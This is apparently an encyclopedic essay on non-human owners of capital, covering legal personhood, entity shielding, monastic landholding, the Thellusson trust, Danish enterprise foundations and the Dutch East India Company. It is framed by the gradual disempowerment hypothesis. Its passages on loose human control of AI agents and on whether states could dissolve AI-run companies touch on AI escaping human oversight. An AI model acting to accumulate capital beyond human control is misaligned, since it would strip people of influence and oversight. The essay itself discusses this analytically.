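# Non-human owners of capital, from chartered companies to AI agents

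## What it takes for something other than a human to own property

A non-human economic actor is an entity other than a human being that holds property and trades in its own name, or in practice for itself. Business corporations are the most familiar example, but monasteries, trading companies and charitable foundations have also held land and money this way for centuries. Such bodies outlive their members, borrow, go to court and lobby governments. Software has now begun to hold money too, through AI agents. These are AI systems that pursue a task over many steps and can take actions such as paying a bill or agreeing to a contract. Argentina's 2026 company-law bill proposes a company that AI would operate.

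Large-scale property ownership by AI agents might change little, since people have long lived alongside corporations, which can be rich and potentially immortal. It might change a great deal if the gradual disempowerment hypothesis is right, and humans lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and the state. The history of corporations is the best evidence available on either view, and understanding it requires some law, beginning with the legal meaning of "person".

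### Legal persons

A legal person is anything the law lets own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. In *Legal Personhood*, Kurki (2023) describes two main groups: natural persons, meaning human beings once born, and artificial persons, such as limited companies and states. Kurki distinguishes both from moral persons, who can deliberate about right and wrong, and from metaphysical persons, who are the same person at 10 and at 70. A company can own a factory without being a moral or metaphysical person, and without being conscious.

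An entity can have some of the powers in the bundle without having the others. An infant can hold rights, but somebody else has to administer them. Kurki calls this passive legal personhood, as opposed to the active legal personhood of a sane adult. Under coverture, an old common-law doctrine, a married woman's legal status largely merged into her husband's, although nobody doubted that she had a mind. Chesterman (2026) recounts in *From Slaves to Synths?* that a Roman slave had no legal personality, yet could operate as more than the master's agent under an arrangement called *peculium*.

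Lawyers have never agreed on a definition of a legal person. The usual one is anything that holds legal rights or duties. In 2014 a New York court instead required both when it rejected a claim on behalf of a chimpanzee, and Kurki objects that infants would fail that test too. Kurki's chapter *Why Things Can Hold Rights* treats legal personality as a matter of degree, made up of separate "incidents". This view is the most useful here because an AI agent could acquire some of the powers without the others, such as control of a wallet without standing to sue whoever empties it.

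Chesterman separates the instrumental reasons for a state to give such powers to something that isn't human (it makes trade and liability simpler) from the inherent ones (the entity matters morally). The ordinary case for corporations is instrumental. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) also make an instrumental argument for a company that humans own and AIs run, and they say it does not depend on the AIs being conscious. Chesterman accepts that most states could grant AI systems legal personality but thinks none should for now, because personality would let a manufacturer blame the machine for an accident, and the machine could not pay damages if it owned nothing.

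*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) finds that every legislature and court that has decided the legal status of AI systems has classed them as objects. It also draws a distinction that matters for control, between natural persons, who exist anyway and whom the law *recognises*, and corporate persons, which the law *constitutes*.

### Keeping capital apart from people

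A non-human entity must be allowed to own property, which is easy to arrange, but it must also keep that property when the people involved with it go bankrupt, quarrel or die.

Hansmann and Kraakman (2000), in *The Essential Role of Organizational Law*, argue that before strangers will sensibly contract with a firm, it needs someone with authority to commit it and a pool of assets that creditors can seize if it defaults. An individual has both, because the law gives each adult the power to make binding contracts and lets creditors go after whatever that adult owns. For an entity, the law has to mark out a pool of assets that belongs to the entity and not to its members, which is called asset partitioning. Hansmann, Kraakman and Squire (2006), in *Law and the Rise of the Firm*, call the protection of the firm's assets from its owners' private creditors *entity shielding*, and the protection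 of the owners' private assets from the firm's creditors *owner shielding*. Limited liability is complete owner shielding, so shareholders can lose what they put in, but the firm's creditors cannot pursue them for more.

Hansmann and colleagues rank entity shielding above limited liability, though limited liability gets most of the attention, and the history supports their ranking. Britain allowed incorporation as of right in 1844 and added limited liability only in 1855, as an option. California held shareholders liable for a proportional share of their corporation's debts from 1849 until 1931. Corporations operated under both regimes, but significant modern firms without entity shielding are almost unknown.

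An example shows what the shield does. Suppose Anna, Ben and Clara own a flour mill in equal shares. The mill is worth $300,000 as a working business but would bring $180,000 if broken up and sold. It owes its suppliers $60,000. Anna also owes a bank $40,000 for a debt unrelated to the mill, and she cannot pay it.

Suppose the mill is a partnership in the United States in 1820. Courts then let a creditor like the bank force immediate liquidation, even if the partners had agreed to stay together for a fixed term. The mill sells for $180,000, and the suppliers are paid their $60,000 first, leaving $40,000 for each of the three partners. The bank recovers everything it is owed. Ben and Clara, who owed the bank nothing, each lose half of a stake that was worth $80,000 before the sale. The suppliers' priority over the bank is itself a weak form of entity shielding, which an English court announced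 for partnerships in 1683, but it does not keep the mill running.

Partnership law has softened since. The Iowa Legislature's *Partner's transferable interest subject to charging order*, a section of that state's partnership act, lets a court give the bank a charging order, which is a lien on Anna's interest in the partnership, and direct the mill's payments to Anna towards the debt. The court may also order foreclosure, a forced sale of that interest. According to an official comment on the uniform partnership law, which the Maine Legislature publishes, the buyer may still ask a judge to wind up the business itself once the partnership's agreed term has ended, and the judge may do so if that is equitable.

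Now suppose the three incorporate the mill and take 100 shares each. The bank can seize Anna's shares, which carry a third of the votes and a third of any dividend, but it cannot seize the millstones. To force a liquidation, it would generally need a majority of the shares, so Ben or Clara would have to agree. Hansmann and colleagues call this protection strong entity shielding. If a charitable trust owned the mill and Anna were one of its beneficiaries, the bank would have no claim on the mill and could not even take her place among them.

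The partners could hardly have arranged this shield by contract. Anna would have to persuade every private lender, present and future, to give up any claim on the mill. Those lenders would charge her more, while all three partners would share the benefit of cheaper credit for the business. She would therefore be tempted to leave the clause out of her loan agreements, and Ben and Clara would have trouble finding out. The shield works because the law imposes it on lenders who never agreed to it.

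### Capital that members cannot take back

Members and their heirs, like creditors, can break up a business. A partner's death dissolved an English partnership, but when a shareholder in a joint stock company died, the shares passed to the heirs and the company continued. An entity's ability to outlive its members without its property changing hands is called perpetual succession.

Blair (2003) argues in *Locking in Capital* that this permanence, more than limited liability, drew American businesses to the corporate form. The states had issued only 335 business charters by 1800, but the country had nearly 500,000 business corporations by 1890. Money that shareholders paid in could be returned to them only if the board of directors approved. This made the firm safer for banks and suppliers to deal with, and let it invest in specialised machinery that would take decades to pay off. Blair therefore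 avoids calling shareholders "owners", since an owner in the ordinary sense could take the property back.

Scholars disagree about how much of this needed special law. Hansmann and colleagues point out that partners could always promise one another not to withdraw, and that the law is indispensable only for binding outsiders, such as Anna's bank, who promised nothing. Ricks (2017), in *Organizational Law as Commitment Device*, thinks they underrate the problem among the members themselves. The usual remedy for a broken contract is damages, so a partner who is willing to pay can still take a vital machine. Partnership and corporate law prevents this by ending each member's property in specific assets, so no member has a machine of their own to take. Ricks finds this feature even in nineteenth-century partnership treatises, although the rules they described appeared to give legal title to individual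 partners.

For the history of non-human owners, there is little need to decide whether protection from creditors or protection from division among heirs matters more. A non-human owner needs both to accumulate wealth for centuries. A fortune that creditors cannot reach but heirs can divide may last only one generation.

### How an entity drifts from the people behind it

Somebody must still decide how to use locked-in capital, but it need not be anyone who contributed it. Economists call someone who acts for another person or body an *agent*, and the person or body to whom the agent answers the *principal*. The *residual claimant* is entitled to whatever is left after the entity has paid its debts. A shopkeeper working alone is both manager and residual claimant. In the incorporated mill, the shareholders are the residual claimants, while directors and managers decide how to use the capital.

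Say the manager wants to build a second mill and Ben would rather have a dividend. As a partner, Ben could have put pressure on the manager by threatening to leave with a third of the value. Incorporation removed that option, which is why Hansmann and colleagues count exploitation by those in control among the costs of strong entity shielding. Ben can sell the shares, but the buyer would have the same manager. And if the mill had 10,000 shareholders, hardly any of them would find it worth the trouble to check on the second mill. This gap between what principals want and what agents do is called the principal-agent problem.

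A company can act against its shareholders' wishes without anyone cheating. Blair notes that a board has to represent the interests of the corporation, even when these conflict with the interests of individual shareholders. Watson, in *Viewing Artificial Persons in the AI Age Through the Lens of History*, dates the practice to 1657, when the English East India Company's board took on the duty to serve the company's permanent capital fund instead of following shareholders' instructions. Watson adds several reasons why decent people may do harm together. Companies split ownership, control and execution among different people, membership of a group weakens each person's sense of responsibility, and directors feel bound to maximise the value of the fund. Watson calls companies under such boards "almost automated entities". That may overstate it, since boards do change course, but people can make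 every decision in a company without any of them having chosen its overall direction.

### Three questions for every case

Someone who owns a bicycle decides where it goes, benefits from using it, and is the person it would have to be taken from. The devices described above separate these aspects of ownership, so it helps to ask who directs the capital, who receives its gains, and who can take it away. The answers on paper for some standard legal forms are as follows.

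| Form | Who directs the capital | Who receives its gains | Who can take it away |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sole trader | The trader | The trader | Any of the trader's creditors, business or private |
| Partnership at will | The partners | The partners | The firm's creditors; a partner who leaves; sometimes a partner's private creditors |
| Business corporation | Directors and the managers they appoint | Shareholders | The corporation's creditors; a majority of shareholders; the state |
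| Charitable trust | Trustees | Beneficiaries, or a stated purpose | The trust's own creditors; the state |

In every column, what happens in practice can differ from the formal rules. Managers, for example, may pay themselves much of what shareholders expected to receive. The last column deserves the most suspicion. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that the state cannot remove the basic rights of human beings but may lawfully dissolve the corporations it creates, including any that AI would run. This seems right as a statement of legal power, but only the historical cases can show whether a government will use that power against a body that lends it money or employs its voters.

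Those cases differ from AI because every corporation so far has acted through human beings. Delaware, for example, requires a corporation's directors to be natural persons, as Arbel and colleagues note. Even the rivers that some countries have made legal persons fit this pattern if, as Alexander and colleagues argue, the legal person is an organisation of humans with rights and duties concerning the river, rather than the water itself. Chesterman argues that the analogy between corporations and AI fails here, because people can trace a corporation's decisions back to human agents and shareholders, while an AI system may be opaque even to its makers.

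Human staff also limit a corporation in ways that no charter mentions. A director can refuse an order or go to prison for obeying it. Managers retire and die, so control has to pass to somebody new. Company law did not have to create these limits, but if AI agents filled the same posts, somebody would have to design substitutes. Arbel and colleagues stress that human control over agents is already loose, since agents make countless decisions that no human reviews, in pursuit of goals that emerge from training, instructions and stored memories that nobody fully controls.

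Watson takes the opposite view and regards AI on the board as an incremental change, because human directors already serve the capital fund under tight constraints. This seems right about what boards are for, but a board is only a handful of people. AI agents could also take over the work of everyone below it, and people who own no shares would then lose the wages through which they receive part of what a company earns.

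## Owners without shareholders: monasteries, the Thellusson will and foundations

Unlike a business corporation, a monastery or charitable foundation has no shareholders who can hope for its profits. A private trust can also go for decades with nobody entitled to its gains, if its founder leaves everything to unborn descendants. English and later American lawmakers have tried to limit such capital since the thirteenth century. The right limit depends on how the capital grows. Monasteries grew through gifts of land, the trust in Peter Thellusson's will of 1797 was meant to grow by saving its income, and Denmark's large foundations grow with the companies they control.

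### The landlord that never died

Nearly every landholder in medieval England held land from a lord, who held it from a higher lord or from the king. Much of a lord's income came from events in a tenant's life. An heir paid to take over the land. If the heir was a child, the lord kept the profits until the child came of age, and could also sell the child's marriage. Land went back to the lord if a tenant died without heirs, and traitors forfeited their land.

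An abbey had perpetual succession, so its lord never received the payment an heir made to take over land. The lord also lost the income he could have gained when a tenant inherited as a child, married or committed treason. Lawyers called this kind of holding *mortmain*, or "dead hand". Suppose a baron grants a manor to a knight in return for military service, and the knight passes it on to an abbey for a rent of one pound of pepper a year. If the knight dies and leaves a child as heir, the baron is entitled to the profits of the knight's holding, which are now a pound of pepper a year instead of the manor's income. Some tenants deliberately avoided feudal dues by giving land to a religious house that had a royal exemption, then taking it back as the house's tenants and claiming the exemption for themselves.

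Land that went to an abbey also tended to stay there. Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer (2015), in *The Long-Run Impact of the Dissolution of the English Monasteries*, note that monasteries could not legally sell their land. Lay families sold their land, lost it by backing the losing side in a war, or died out, so over time land moved mostly from families to the Church. Even if lay owners gave away only one acre in every thousand they held each year, the Church would have 18% of the land after 200 years, provided none came back.

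Gifts mattered so much because monasteries spent most of what they earned. *God and Mammon* (Peyton 2025) reports that about half of their income went on food and drink, and that the monks of Durham averaged a pint of wine and a gallon of ale a day. Servants outnumbered monks and nuns by about three to one. Estimates of the share of income that went to the poor range from 2.5% to 7%. An abbot and his officials directed the capital. The gains went to people who lived in or near the monastery and to patrons, who received prayers, but none of them could demand a share of the land.

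A law against gifts was therefore a reasonable way to stop the growth. The 1217 version of Magna Carta had already banned giving land to a religious house and taking it back as a tenant. The statute of 1279 forbade religious bodies to acquire any land, even at a full rent. If one did, its immediate lord could seize the land. If that lord did nothing, the right passed to the next lord up, and so on to the king, so everyone who stood to lose had a reason to enforce the law. The statute of 1290, *Quia Emptores*, stopped tenants from creating new tenancies beneath themselves, as the knight did with the manor. Whoever acquired land now had to take the seller's place under the same lord, and gifts to the Church needed the king's consent.

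Kings often gave that consent, usually for a fee. Donors could also avoid the statutes through the *use*, in which an owner transferred land to friends who promised to hold it for the benefit of an abbey. The abbey received the income without holding the title. Parliament extended the ban to uses in 1391, but landowners kept creating them for other purposes, and the use developed into the modern trust.

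The law seems to have slowed monastic growth a great deal, although some historians have dismissed the statutes as ineffective. England had 35 monasteries on the eve of the Norman Conquest, and donors founded about 600 more in the century after it. Heldring and colleagues find that endowment had effectively stopped by about 1300, and they credit Magna Carta and the two statutes. Wealthy donors turned to chantries, which were private chapels within churches, so some of the giving may have changed form. The law did not take back anything the monasteries already had.

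### How much land, and how the Crown took it

Peyton estimates that the monasteries held between a twentieth and a sixth of all land in England. Heldring and colleagues give a third, but are inconsistent about whether this means the monasteries alone or the whole Church, including cathedrals and parishes. Even for the whole Church a third looks high, since their own figures for 1436 put the Church and the Crown together at 25–35%. The monasteries' income, which gives a partial check, was about £162,000 a year, or roughly 11% of English agricultural output. Three quarters of that income came largely from land and rents, and rent is only part of what land produces, so the monasteries probably held well over a twentieth of the land.

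English rulers had closed some monasteries before Henry VIII closed them all. During the Hundred Years War they dissolved priories that depended on French houses, and in the 1520s Cardinal Wolsey closed about twenty monasteries to pay for a college and a school. Henry became head of the English Church in 1534, which ended the Pope's protection of the monasteries, and in 1535 he had commissioners survey the income of every religious house. An act of 1536 dissolved houses with incomes below £200 a year. The Crown then pressed the larger houses into nominally voluntary surrenders and executed several abbots, including the abbot of Glastonbury. By 1540 all of the roughly 825 houses had closed, and the Crown had given the monks and nuns pensions.

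Money was an obvious motive for closing the monasteries, but Peyton thinks religion and politics reinforced it. Many monks had opposed the king's divorce, and the Crown also closed the friaries, most of which had almost no property to take.

The closures set off the Pilgrimage of Grace, the largest rebellion that any Tudor monarch faced. Peyton compared the places where rebels gathered with the survey of 1535 and found that parishes with more monastic land were more likely to rebel, and rebelled sooner. The link was strongest where tenants rather than hired labourers probably worked the land, which Peyton interprets as a sign that tenants feared eviction. Heldring and colleagues found that only 13% of the 2,136 monastic tenancies whose terms they could establish were perpetual, compared with about a third of all English land, because monasteries had bargained harder than other landlords after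 the Black Death. Many monastic tenants therefore had leases that a new landlord could decline to renew, which gave them a reason to defend the abbeys.

The rebels dispersed after the king made false promises of clemency. The Crown took gold and silver worth about £75,000, nearly twice its previous annual income, and land that roughly quadrupled its revenue. To pay for wars with France and Scotland, it had sold two thirds of the land by 1547, mostly at twenty times the annual income it produced.

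Most of the land went to the gentry, the class just below the great aristocrats. Their share of English land rose from about 25% in 1436 to 45–50% in 1688, while the combined share of Church and Crown fell to 5–10%. In Devon, Peyton finds that families with the surnames of monastic land buyers were still richer than comparable families well into the nineteenth century. So the dissolution returned the land to human owners, but most of the benefit went to people who could afford to buy it in the 1540s.

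It is less clear whether monastic ownership had held the economy back. Heldring and colleagues find that parishes where monasteries had owned property were later more industrial than others, by one percentage point against an average of four per cent. They attribute this to the freedom to sell the land and to the shorter leases that the monasteries had themselves negotiated. Peyton's results for Devon are weaker. Parishes with more monastic land had slightly more people working in services, but the effect disappears in larger districts.

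### A will that paid nobody

Peter Thellusson was a banker and merchant from a Swiss banking family. According to the Scottish Law Commission's *Discussion Paper on Accumulation of Income and Lifetime of Private Trusts* (2010), he came to England in 1760, financed shipping, bought sugar plantations in the Caribbean and died in 1797 with about £800,000. His will provided for his widow and children and left the remaining roughly £600,000 to trustees.

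The trustees were to spend the fund's income on more land and pay nothing to anyone until all of Thellusson's sons had died, along with every grandson or later male descendant who was alive or in the womb when Thellusson died. There were nine such people in all. The trustees would then divide the fund into three parts, one for the eldest male-line descendant of each son. If there were no such descendants, the money would go towards paying off the national debt.

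English law already had a time limit for such arrangements, the *rule against perpetuities*. It lets an owner leave open who will get some property, but this must be settled no later than 21 years after the death of somebody who was alive when the gift took effect. Thellusson's will complied. The nine relatives served only to measure the time, but the rule did not require any of them to inherit.

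The family went to court within nine months. In 1799 the Lord Chancellor, Lord Loughborough, called the will "unkind" and "illiberal" but upheld it, because a judge could not make a new law to defeat it. The House of Lords agreed in 1805, in *Thellusson v Woodford*, reasoning that an owner who may tie up a fund for a certain period may also tie up its income for that period.

The arithmetic alarmed people. A sum *P* growing at a rate *r* for *t* years becomes *P*(1 + *r*)^*t*. At 5%, £600,000 doubles about every 14 years and reaches £18.3 million after 70. The lowest estimate the court heard was a little over £19 million, and *The Lurking Rule Against Accumulations of Income* (Sitkoff, 2005) reports projections as high as £38.4 million. For comparison, the British government had borrowed £500,000 from the Bank of England in 1790. Land also brought political influence, and the eldest Thellusson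 son had already bought a seat in Parliament. Lord Hawkesbury warned of so much property in one person's hands "to the danger and injury of the State".

Loughborough could make new law in Parliament, and did. The Accumulations Act 1800 passed by 50 votes to 3, before the Lords had even heard the family's appeal. It allowed an owner to order the accumulation of income for only one of four periods:

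- the owner's own life
- 21 years from the owner's death
- the childhood of anyone alive or in the womb at the owner's death
- the childhood of anyone who would be entitled to the income if they were an adult

If an owner ordered a longer accumulation, the extra years were void, and the income went to whoever would otherwise have received it. The Act set no direct limit on a fund's size, but because growth compounds, limiting the time greatly restricted how large a fund could become. If the Act had applied to Thellusson's will, the trustees could have accumulated income for 21 years after his death, and at 5% the fund would have reached about £1.7 million. But the Act did not apply to wills already in effect, so the trust continued.

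### Where the millions went

The last of the nine died in 1856. Sitkoff reports that the fund had not reached £1 million, and according to an account quoted by the Scottish Law Commission, it was worth little more than half a million pounds in 1859. A fund of £600,000 would have grown to the following amounts over 59 years.

| Annual growth after all costs | Value in 1856 |
| --- | --- |
| 5% | £10.7 million |
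| 4% | £6.1 million |
| 3% | £3.4 million |
| 2% | £1.9 million |
| 1% | £1.1 million |
| 0% | £0.6 million |

The real fund thus grew by less than 0.9% a year, and may not have grown at all.

Legal costs, the usual explanation, can account for only a small part of the Thellusson fund's shortfall, which was around £10 million against the 5% projection. The litigation lasted about sixty years, produced more than 950 court orders and cost around £150,000. Spread evenly, that is roughly £2,500 a year, which would have grown to about £840,000 by 1856 if invested at 5%.

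Most of the gap seems to come from income that was never added to the capital. Lord Brougham, a later Lord Chancellor, said in 1831 that the estate had brought in nearly £20,000 a year when Thellusson died and little more than £22,000 a year after 33 years. An income of £20,000 on £600,000 is a 3.3% return, so the fund was not earning 5% even at the start. Still, reinvesting all the income at that rate would have raised it to almost £60,000 a year by 1831.

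The historian George Keeton, whom the Scottish Law Commission quotes, blamed the shortfall on the "unflagging efforts" of the family and the legal profession. The Court of Chancery, which supervised trusts, would not settle a single doubtful point without taking over administration of the whole estate. Sitkoff adds that trusts pay fees and commissions that an ordinary owner avoids, and that trust law long pushed trustees towards bonds and mortgages with fixed returns. The trustees may also have bought land at high wartime prices that fell after 1815.

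Benjamin Franklin's experiment did little better, even though charitable trusts were exempt from the rule against accumulation. Franklin, who died in 1790, left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia. Each fund was to grow for 100 years, after which most of the money would go to public purposes and the rest would grow for another 100. By 1990 the Boston fund had less than $5 million and the Philadelphia fund less than half as much.

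A fund that spends nothing can grow faster than other owners' wealth with only average investments, as long as it keeps its costs down, because other owners spend part of their returns. Sitkoff's condition is therefore too strict when he concludes that the old fear was misplaced because a trust can amass disproportionate wealth only if it outperforms all other investments. Thellusson's trust failed to keep its costs down because its trustees, lawyers and disappointed relatives all had ways to draw on the income. A fund with fewer such people would come closer to the figures in the upper rows of the table.

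Lawmakers have mostly stopped worrying about accumulation. Britain's Perpetuities and Accumulations Act 2009 removed the limit on it for most English trusts. In 2010 the Scottish Law Commission thought the original concern, that saved income would build up large and politically powerful estates, no longer held, although it still saw a moral problem in letting one generation tie up property for later ones. In the United States, Sitkoff counted twenty states that had abolished the rule against perpetuities for trusts to attract trust business and its fees. About $100 billion had moved to them by 2003. A limit on accumulation is hard to maintain when owners can choose among fifty states that compete for their business. *And the Heirs of His Trust Corpus* (Cronan 2023) calls perpetual trusts a rapidly growing and "vastly underreported" problem, because they can keep wealth within a family and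 avoid tax forever.

### Foundations that own companies

In Denmark, a company's founder can irrevocably give the controlling shares to an *enterprise foundation*, a self-governing body with no owners or members. The foundation usually has both a charitable purpose and a duty to look after the business. The company may still have thousands of other shareholders.

The best-known example is the Novo Nordisk Foundation, established in its present form in 1989. Through an investment company, Novo Holdings, it controls the drug maker Novo Nordisk and the biotechnology company Novonesis. Novo Holdings owns 28.1% of Novo Nordisk, according to its *Annual Results 2025*, but its shares carry extra votes, which give it a majority of the votes. The Carlsberg Foundation, which the brewer J. C. Jacobsen set up in 1876, controls the Carlsberg brewing group with under a third of the shares and most of the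 votes.

A foundation's charter sets the rules for appointing its board. Novo's board largely chooses its own new members, though employees elect some. Its chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, is a former chief executive of Novo Nordisk and now also chairs that company's board. Carlsberg's founder trusted scientists more than businesspeople, and the Royal Danish Academy of Sciences and Letters picks the foundation's directors from its own members. Shareholders and heirs cannot vote out either board, and grant recipients have no right to further grants. A board needs permission from the public authorities to dissolve its foundation or rewrite the charter, and the authorities can also remove directors for serious misconduct.

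These foundations can be very large. Novo Holdings managed assets of DKK 694 billion (€93 billion) at the end of 2025, according to its *Business Operation*, down from DKK 1,060 billion a year earlier, mainly because Novo Nordisk's share price fell. The Novo Nordisk Foundation's *Annual Report 2025* records grants of DKK 10.9 billion that year, so the DKK 366 billion decline equals more than thirty years of grants at the 2025 rate. An ordinary investor with so much in one company would probably have sold some of the shares, but a foundation that exists partly to control the company has a reason to keep them.

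Novo Holdings reports average returns of 8.9% a year over ten years on its investment portfolio, well above its benchmark. Over the same decade, about half of its results came from these investments and half from Novo Group dividends, so it has become more than a holding company for one drug maker. These figures are good but limited evidence on performance, because Novo's foundation is among the most successful in the world and should not be taken as typical. Carlsberg is the better example of longevity. Its foundation has controlled the brewery since the 1880s, through two world wars and a German occupation, and no heir has been able to sell or divide its stake.

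### The American rules of 1969

Congress was much less friendly to this arrangement. Rich American families had used foundations to keep control of their companies while avoiding estate tax, and some of those foundations gave very little to charity. The Tax Reform Act of 1969 put two limits on private foundations, which are charities funded by a narrow source such as one family or company.

One limit is the minimum a foundation must pay out each year. This was originally its net income, or a set percentage of its assets if that was more. A change in 1981 set it at about 5% of the foundation's investment assets, whatever it earns. The other limit is on ownership. A foundation and its main donors, its managers and their families can together generally own no more than 20% of a company's voting stock, or 35% if unrelated people control the company. Congress gave foundations with large existing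 holdings many years to sell, and foundations that are given such shares now normally have five. The penalties are taxes that can eventually take all of an overdue payout, or twice the value of the excess shares. In 2018 Congress loosened the ownership limit for foundations that own the whole of an independently run company and give all its profits to charity, a change that suited the food company Newman's Own.

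Danish law doesn't require foundations to distribute a fixed percentage of their assets, and it lets a board hold back what it reasonably needs to strengthen the foundation. The Novo Nordisk Foundation's grants in 2025 came to about 1.6% of its year-end assets. American rules would have required it to distribute roughly DKK 35 billion, more than three times what it awarded, and to give up control of Novo Nordisk.

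It would still have been enormous. A fund that earns 8.9% and pays out 5% grows by nearly 4% a year before inflation. The payout rule slows the growth of a foundation that earns more than it must distribute and shrinks one that earns less, but it sets no maximum size and no deadline for spending all the money.

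## The Dutch and English East India Companies

Unlike a foundation, the Dutch and English East India companies began with owners, who expected their money back by a fixed date. Both companies later dropped this deadline, and with capital that no shareholder could withdraw, they built forts, raised armies and ruled parts of Asia. The Dutch company collapsed in the 1790s. The English company came to govern most of India, and Parliament took 85 years to remove it from power.

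### An investment with a ten-year limit

Between 1595 and 1601 Dutch merchants sent 66 ships to Asia, mainly for spices. Each expedition was a separate partnership. Its directors sold the cargo when the ships came home, paid out the profits and invited investors to join the next voyage. *An Admiralty for Asia* (Gelderblom, de Jong and Jonker, 2010) reports that merchants who invested in every Amsterdam expedition earned an average of 27% a year.

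Companies from different Dutch ports were competing with one another while the Dutch Republic was at war with Spain, whose king also ruled Portugal. The States General, the Republic's highest political body, wanted a single company that could fight the war in Asia. In March 1602 it chartered the Verenigde Oostindische Compagnie (VOC). The historian Yuval Noah Harari and Argentina's President Javier Milei argued about the VOC in 2026.

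The charter gave the VOC a 21-year monopoly on Dutch shipping east of the Cape of Good Hope and through the Strait of Magellan (Reynders 2009, *A Translation of the Charter of the Dutch East India Company*). There, its representatives could make treaties in the name of the States General, build forts, keep soldiers, and appoint governors and judges. These officials had to swear loyalty to both the States General and the company.

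Any resident of the Dutch Republic could invest as much or as little as they liked in the Dutch East India Company. *The world's first stock exchange* (Petram, 2011) reports that the company raised 6,429,588 guilders, 57% of it from 1,143 investors in Amsterdam. The merchant Isaac le Maire put in 85,000 guilders, and Euronews (2025) mentions a maid, Neeltgen Cornelis, among the subscribers. The company was to present its accounts after ten years, when investors could withdraw their capital.

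To an investor this looked like one of the old partnerships with a longer term. The charter, however, was an agreement between the directors and the state. Gelderblom and colleagues found that only 6 of its 46 articles dealt with shareholders. Shareholders had no vote and no right to see full accounts before 1612. The directors served for life. When one had to be replaced, the others nominated three candidates and the provincial or city government chose one. Two or three of Amsterdam's four mayors were usually directors too. Directors received 1% of what the company spent on sending out ships and 1% of the proceeds from returning cargoes, so they gained from a large fleet even if it lost money.

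### How the capital became permanent

The admiral of the VOC's first fleet carried secret orders for an offensive in Asia, and he could open them only after passing the Cape. Some merchants wanted no part in the fighting. Three directors of the earlier Amsterdam company declined to join the new board, and Le Maire left it in 1605. Gelderblom and colleagues think the cost of the fighting had made him despair of the company's prospects, while Petram attributes his resignation to a quarrel over expenses.

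By 1609 the war was costing more than 400,000 guilders a year, according to *The Formative Years of the Modern Corporation* (Gelderblom, de Jong and Jonker, 2012). Sales barely covered this, and shareholders had not received a single dividend. Cornelis Matelieff de Jonge, an admiral back from Asia, saw that the company's ten-year limit made the problem worse. Current shareholders had little reason to pay for a fort that would mainly benefit the company's owners after 1612, and new investors would have little reason to join that year if the company had not yet secured its position. Matelieff advised the States General to cancel the 1612 liquidation.

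Le Maire protested that this would be illegal and unfair, and that nobody would invest in a company that had broken its word. He also led a syndicate that sold VOC shares it did not own, hoping to buy them later for less. The price soon rose, and the syndicate lost an estimated 45,000 guilders. The States General banned such sales in 1610 at the directors' request.

The directors wanted to be able to say they had already repaid their shareholders. Between 1610 and 1612 they declared dividends of 162.5%, equal to the original investment plus ten years' interest at 6.25%. Someone who had invested 1,000 guilders was due 1,625, but the company offered most of it in mace, pepper and nutmeg, valued at its own official prices. So much spice came onto the market that prices fell, and shareholders complained that the dividends were really worth 125%. Many refused the spices and waited years for cash.

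In July 1612 the States General let the VOC ignore the liquidation, and in November 1613 it excused the directors from presenting accounts, which Gelderblom and colleagues call a "flagrant contravention of the charter". The VOC had become the first business corporation with permanent capital.

*The Emergence of the Corporate Form* (2017) argues, much as Ricks does, that contracts alone could not have achieved this. It also argues that capital of this kind could emerge only where political institutions limited the risk that a ruler would seize it, as they did in the Dutch Republic. The second claim is awkward because the Dutch government had just overridden the investors' rights. An earlier version (2013) accepts this but says that long-term profits ultimately made up for the loss of control. That may be true for investors who kept their shares, but nobody had asked for their consent.

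Because of the broken promise, the company could not expect investors to buy new shares, so it had to finance expansion in other ways, such as borrowing. Creditors could pursue the directors personally, and in 1611 the government of Zeeland threatened some of them with prison over unpaid import duties. The directors rejected this liability in 1623. The VOC thus acquired the features of a modern corporation one at a time, mostly to get out of financial trouble.

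### Selling instead of withdrawing

After 1612, a shareholder who wanted money out of the VOC had to find a buyer for the shares. Buyer and seller went to the company's office, where a bookkeeper moved the shares from one account to the other for 2.80 guilders in fees and tax. People had traded shares since the subscription closed in 1602, but the lock-in made this market essential, because few investors would leave money in a company forever if they could not sell their stake. The Amsterdam office registered 365 transfers in 1609 and 713 in 1639. By the end of the century, the shares were worth five times their nominal value, according to hart.amsterdam's *The birth of the stock market*.

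Like Ben in the incorporated mill, dissatisfied VOC shareholders could sell their shares but could not pressure the directors by threatening to withdraw their money. Investors in the earlier partnerships could at least decline to fund the next voyage.

The shareholders had one good chance to change this in 1622, when the charter came up for renewal and the directors asked for another fifty years. Protesters published angry pamphlets accusing the directors of sending out too many ships to collect their commission. According to Jongh (2010), the protesters cited the English company as a model and urged merchants not to invest in the new Dutch West India Company. The States General renewed the charter for only 21 years. It also limited directors to three-year terms, abolished their commission on outgoing ships and let large shareholders elect representatives to inspect the books.

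These reforms achieved little. Petram finds that many of the candidates were relatives of directors, and that the representatives inspected the books in 1622 and then not again until 1647. They did nothing to enforce the directors' term limits, which also applied to the representatives. Regular dividends kept most other shareholders quiet.

### Jayakarta and the Banda Islands

In 1614 Jan Pieterszoon Coen, soon to become the VOC's governor-general in Asia, proposed that the company seize a permanent base there with the help of Dutch state forces. The board rejected the plan, but the next year it agreed to send more silver and buy more spices, and the extra sales helped pay for the forces Coen wanted. Between December 1618 and December 1621, the company sent 66 ships to Asia. The ships and their cargoes were worth almost 17 million guilders, more than two and a half times the company's original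 capital.

In May 1619 Coen's troops stormed Jayakarta, a port on Java, and burned it down. He built Batavia, now Jakarta, on the ruins as the company's Asian headquarters.

Two years later Coen attacked the Banda Islands, then the world's only significant source of nutmeg and mace. The Dutch had pressed Bandanese leaders into agreeing to sell to nobody else, but the islanders went on trading with English and Asian merchants. Coen's forces executed more than forty leaders, burned villages and shipped hundreds of captives to Batavia. Many other islanders starved in the hills or fled by boat. By rough estimates, the islands had 15,000 inhabitants before the conquest and 1,000 after it. The company then divided the nutmeg groves among Dutch settlers, who used enslaved people to work them and had to sell the crop to the company at a fixed price.

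Shareholders had no vote on any of this, and the directors heard about it months later. The directors kept the islands and sent Coen back for a second term as governor-general in 1627.

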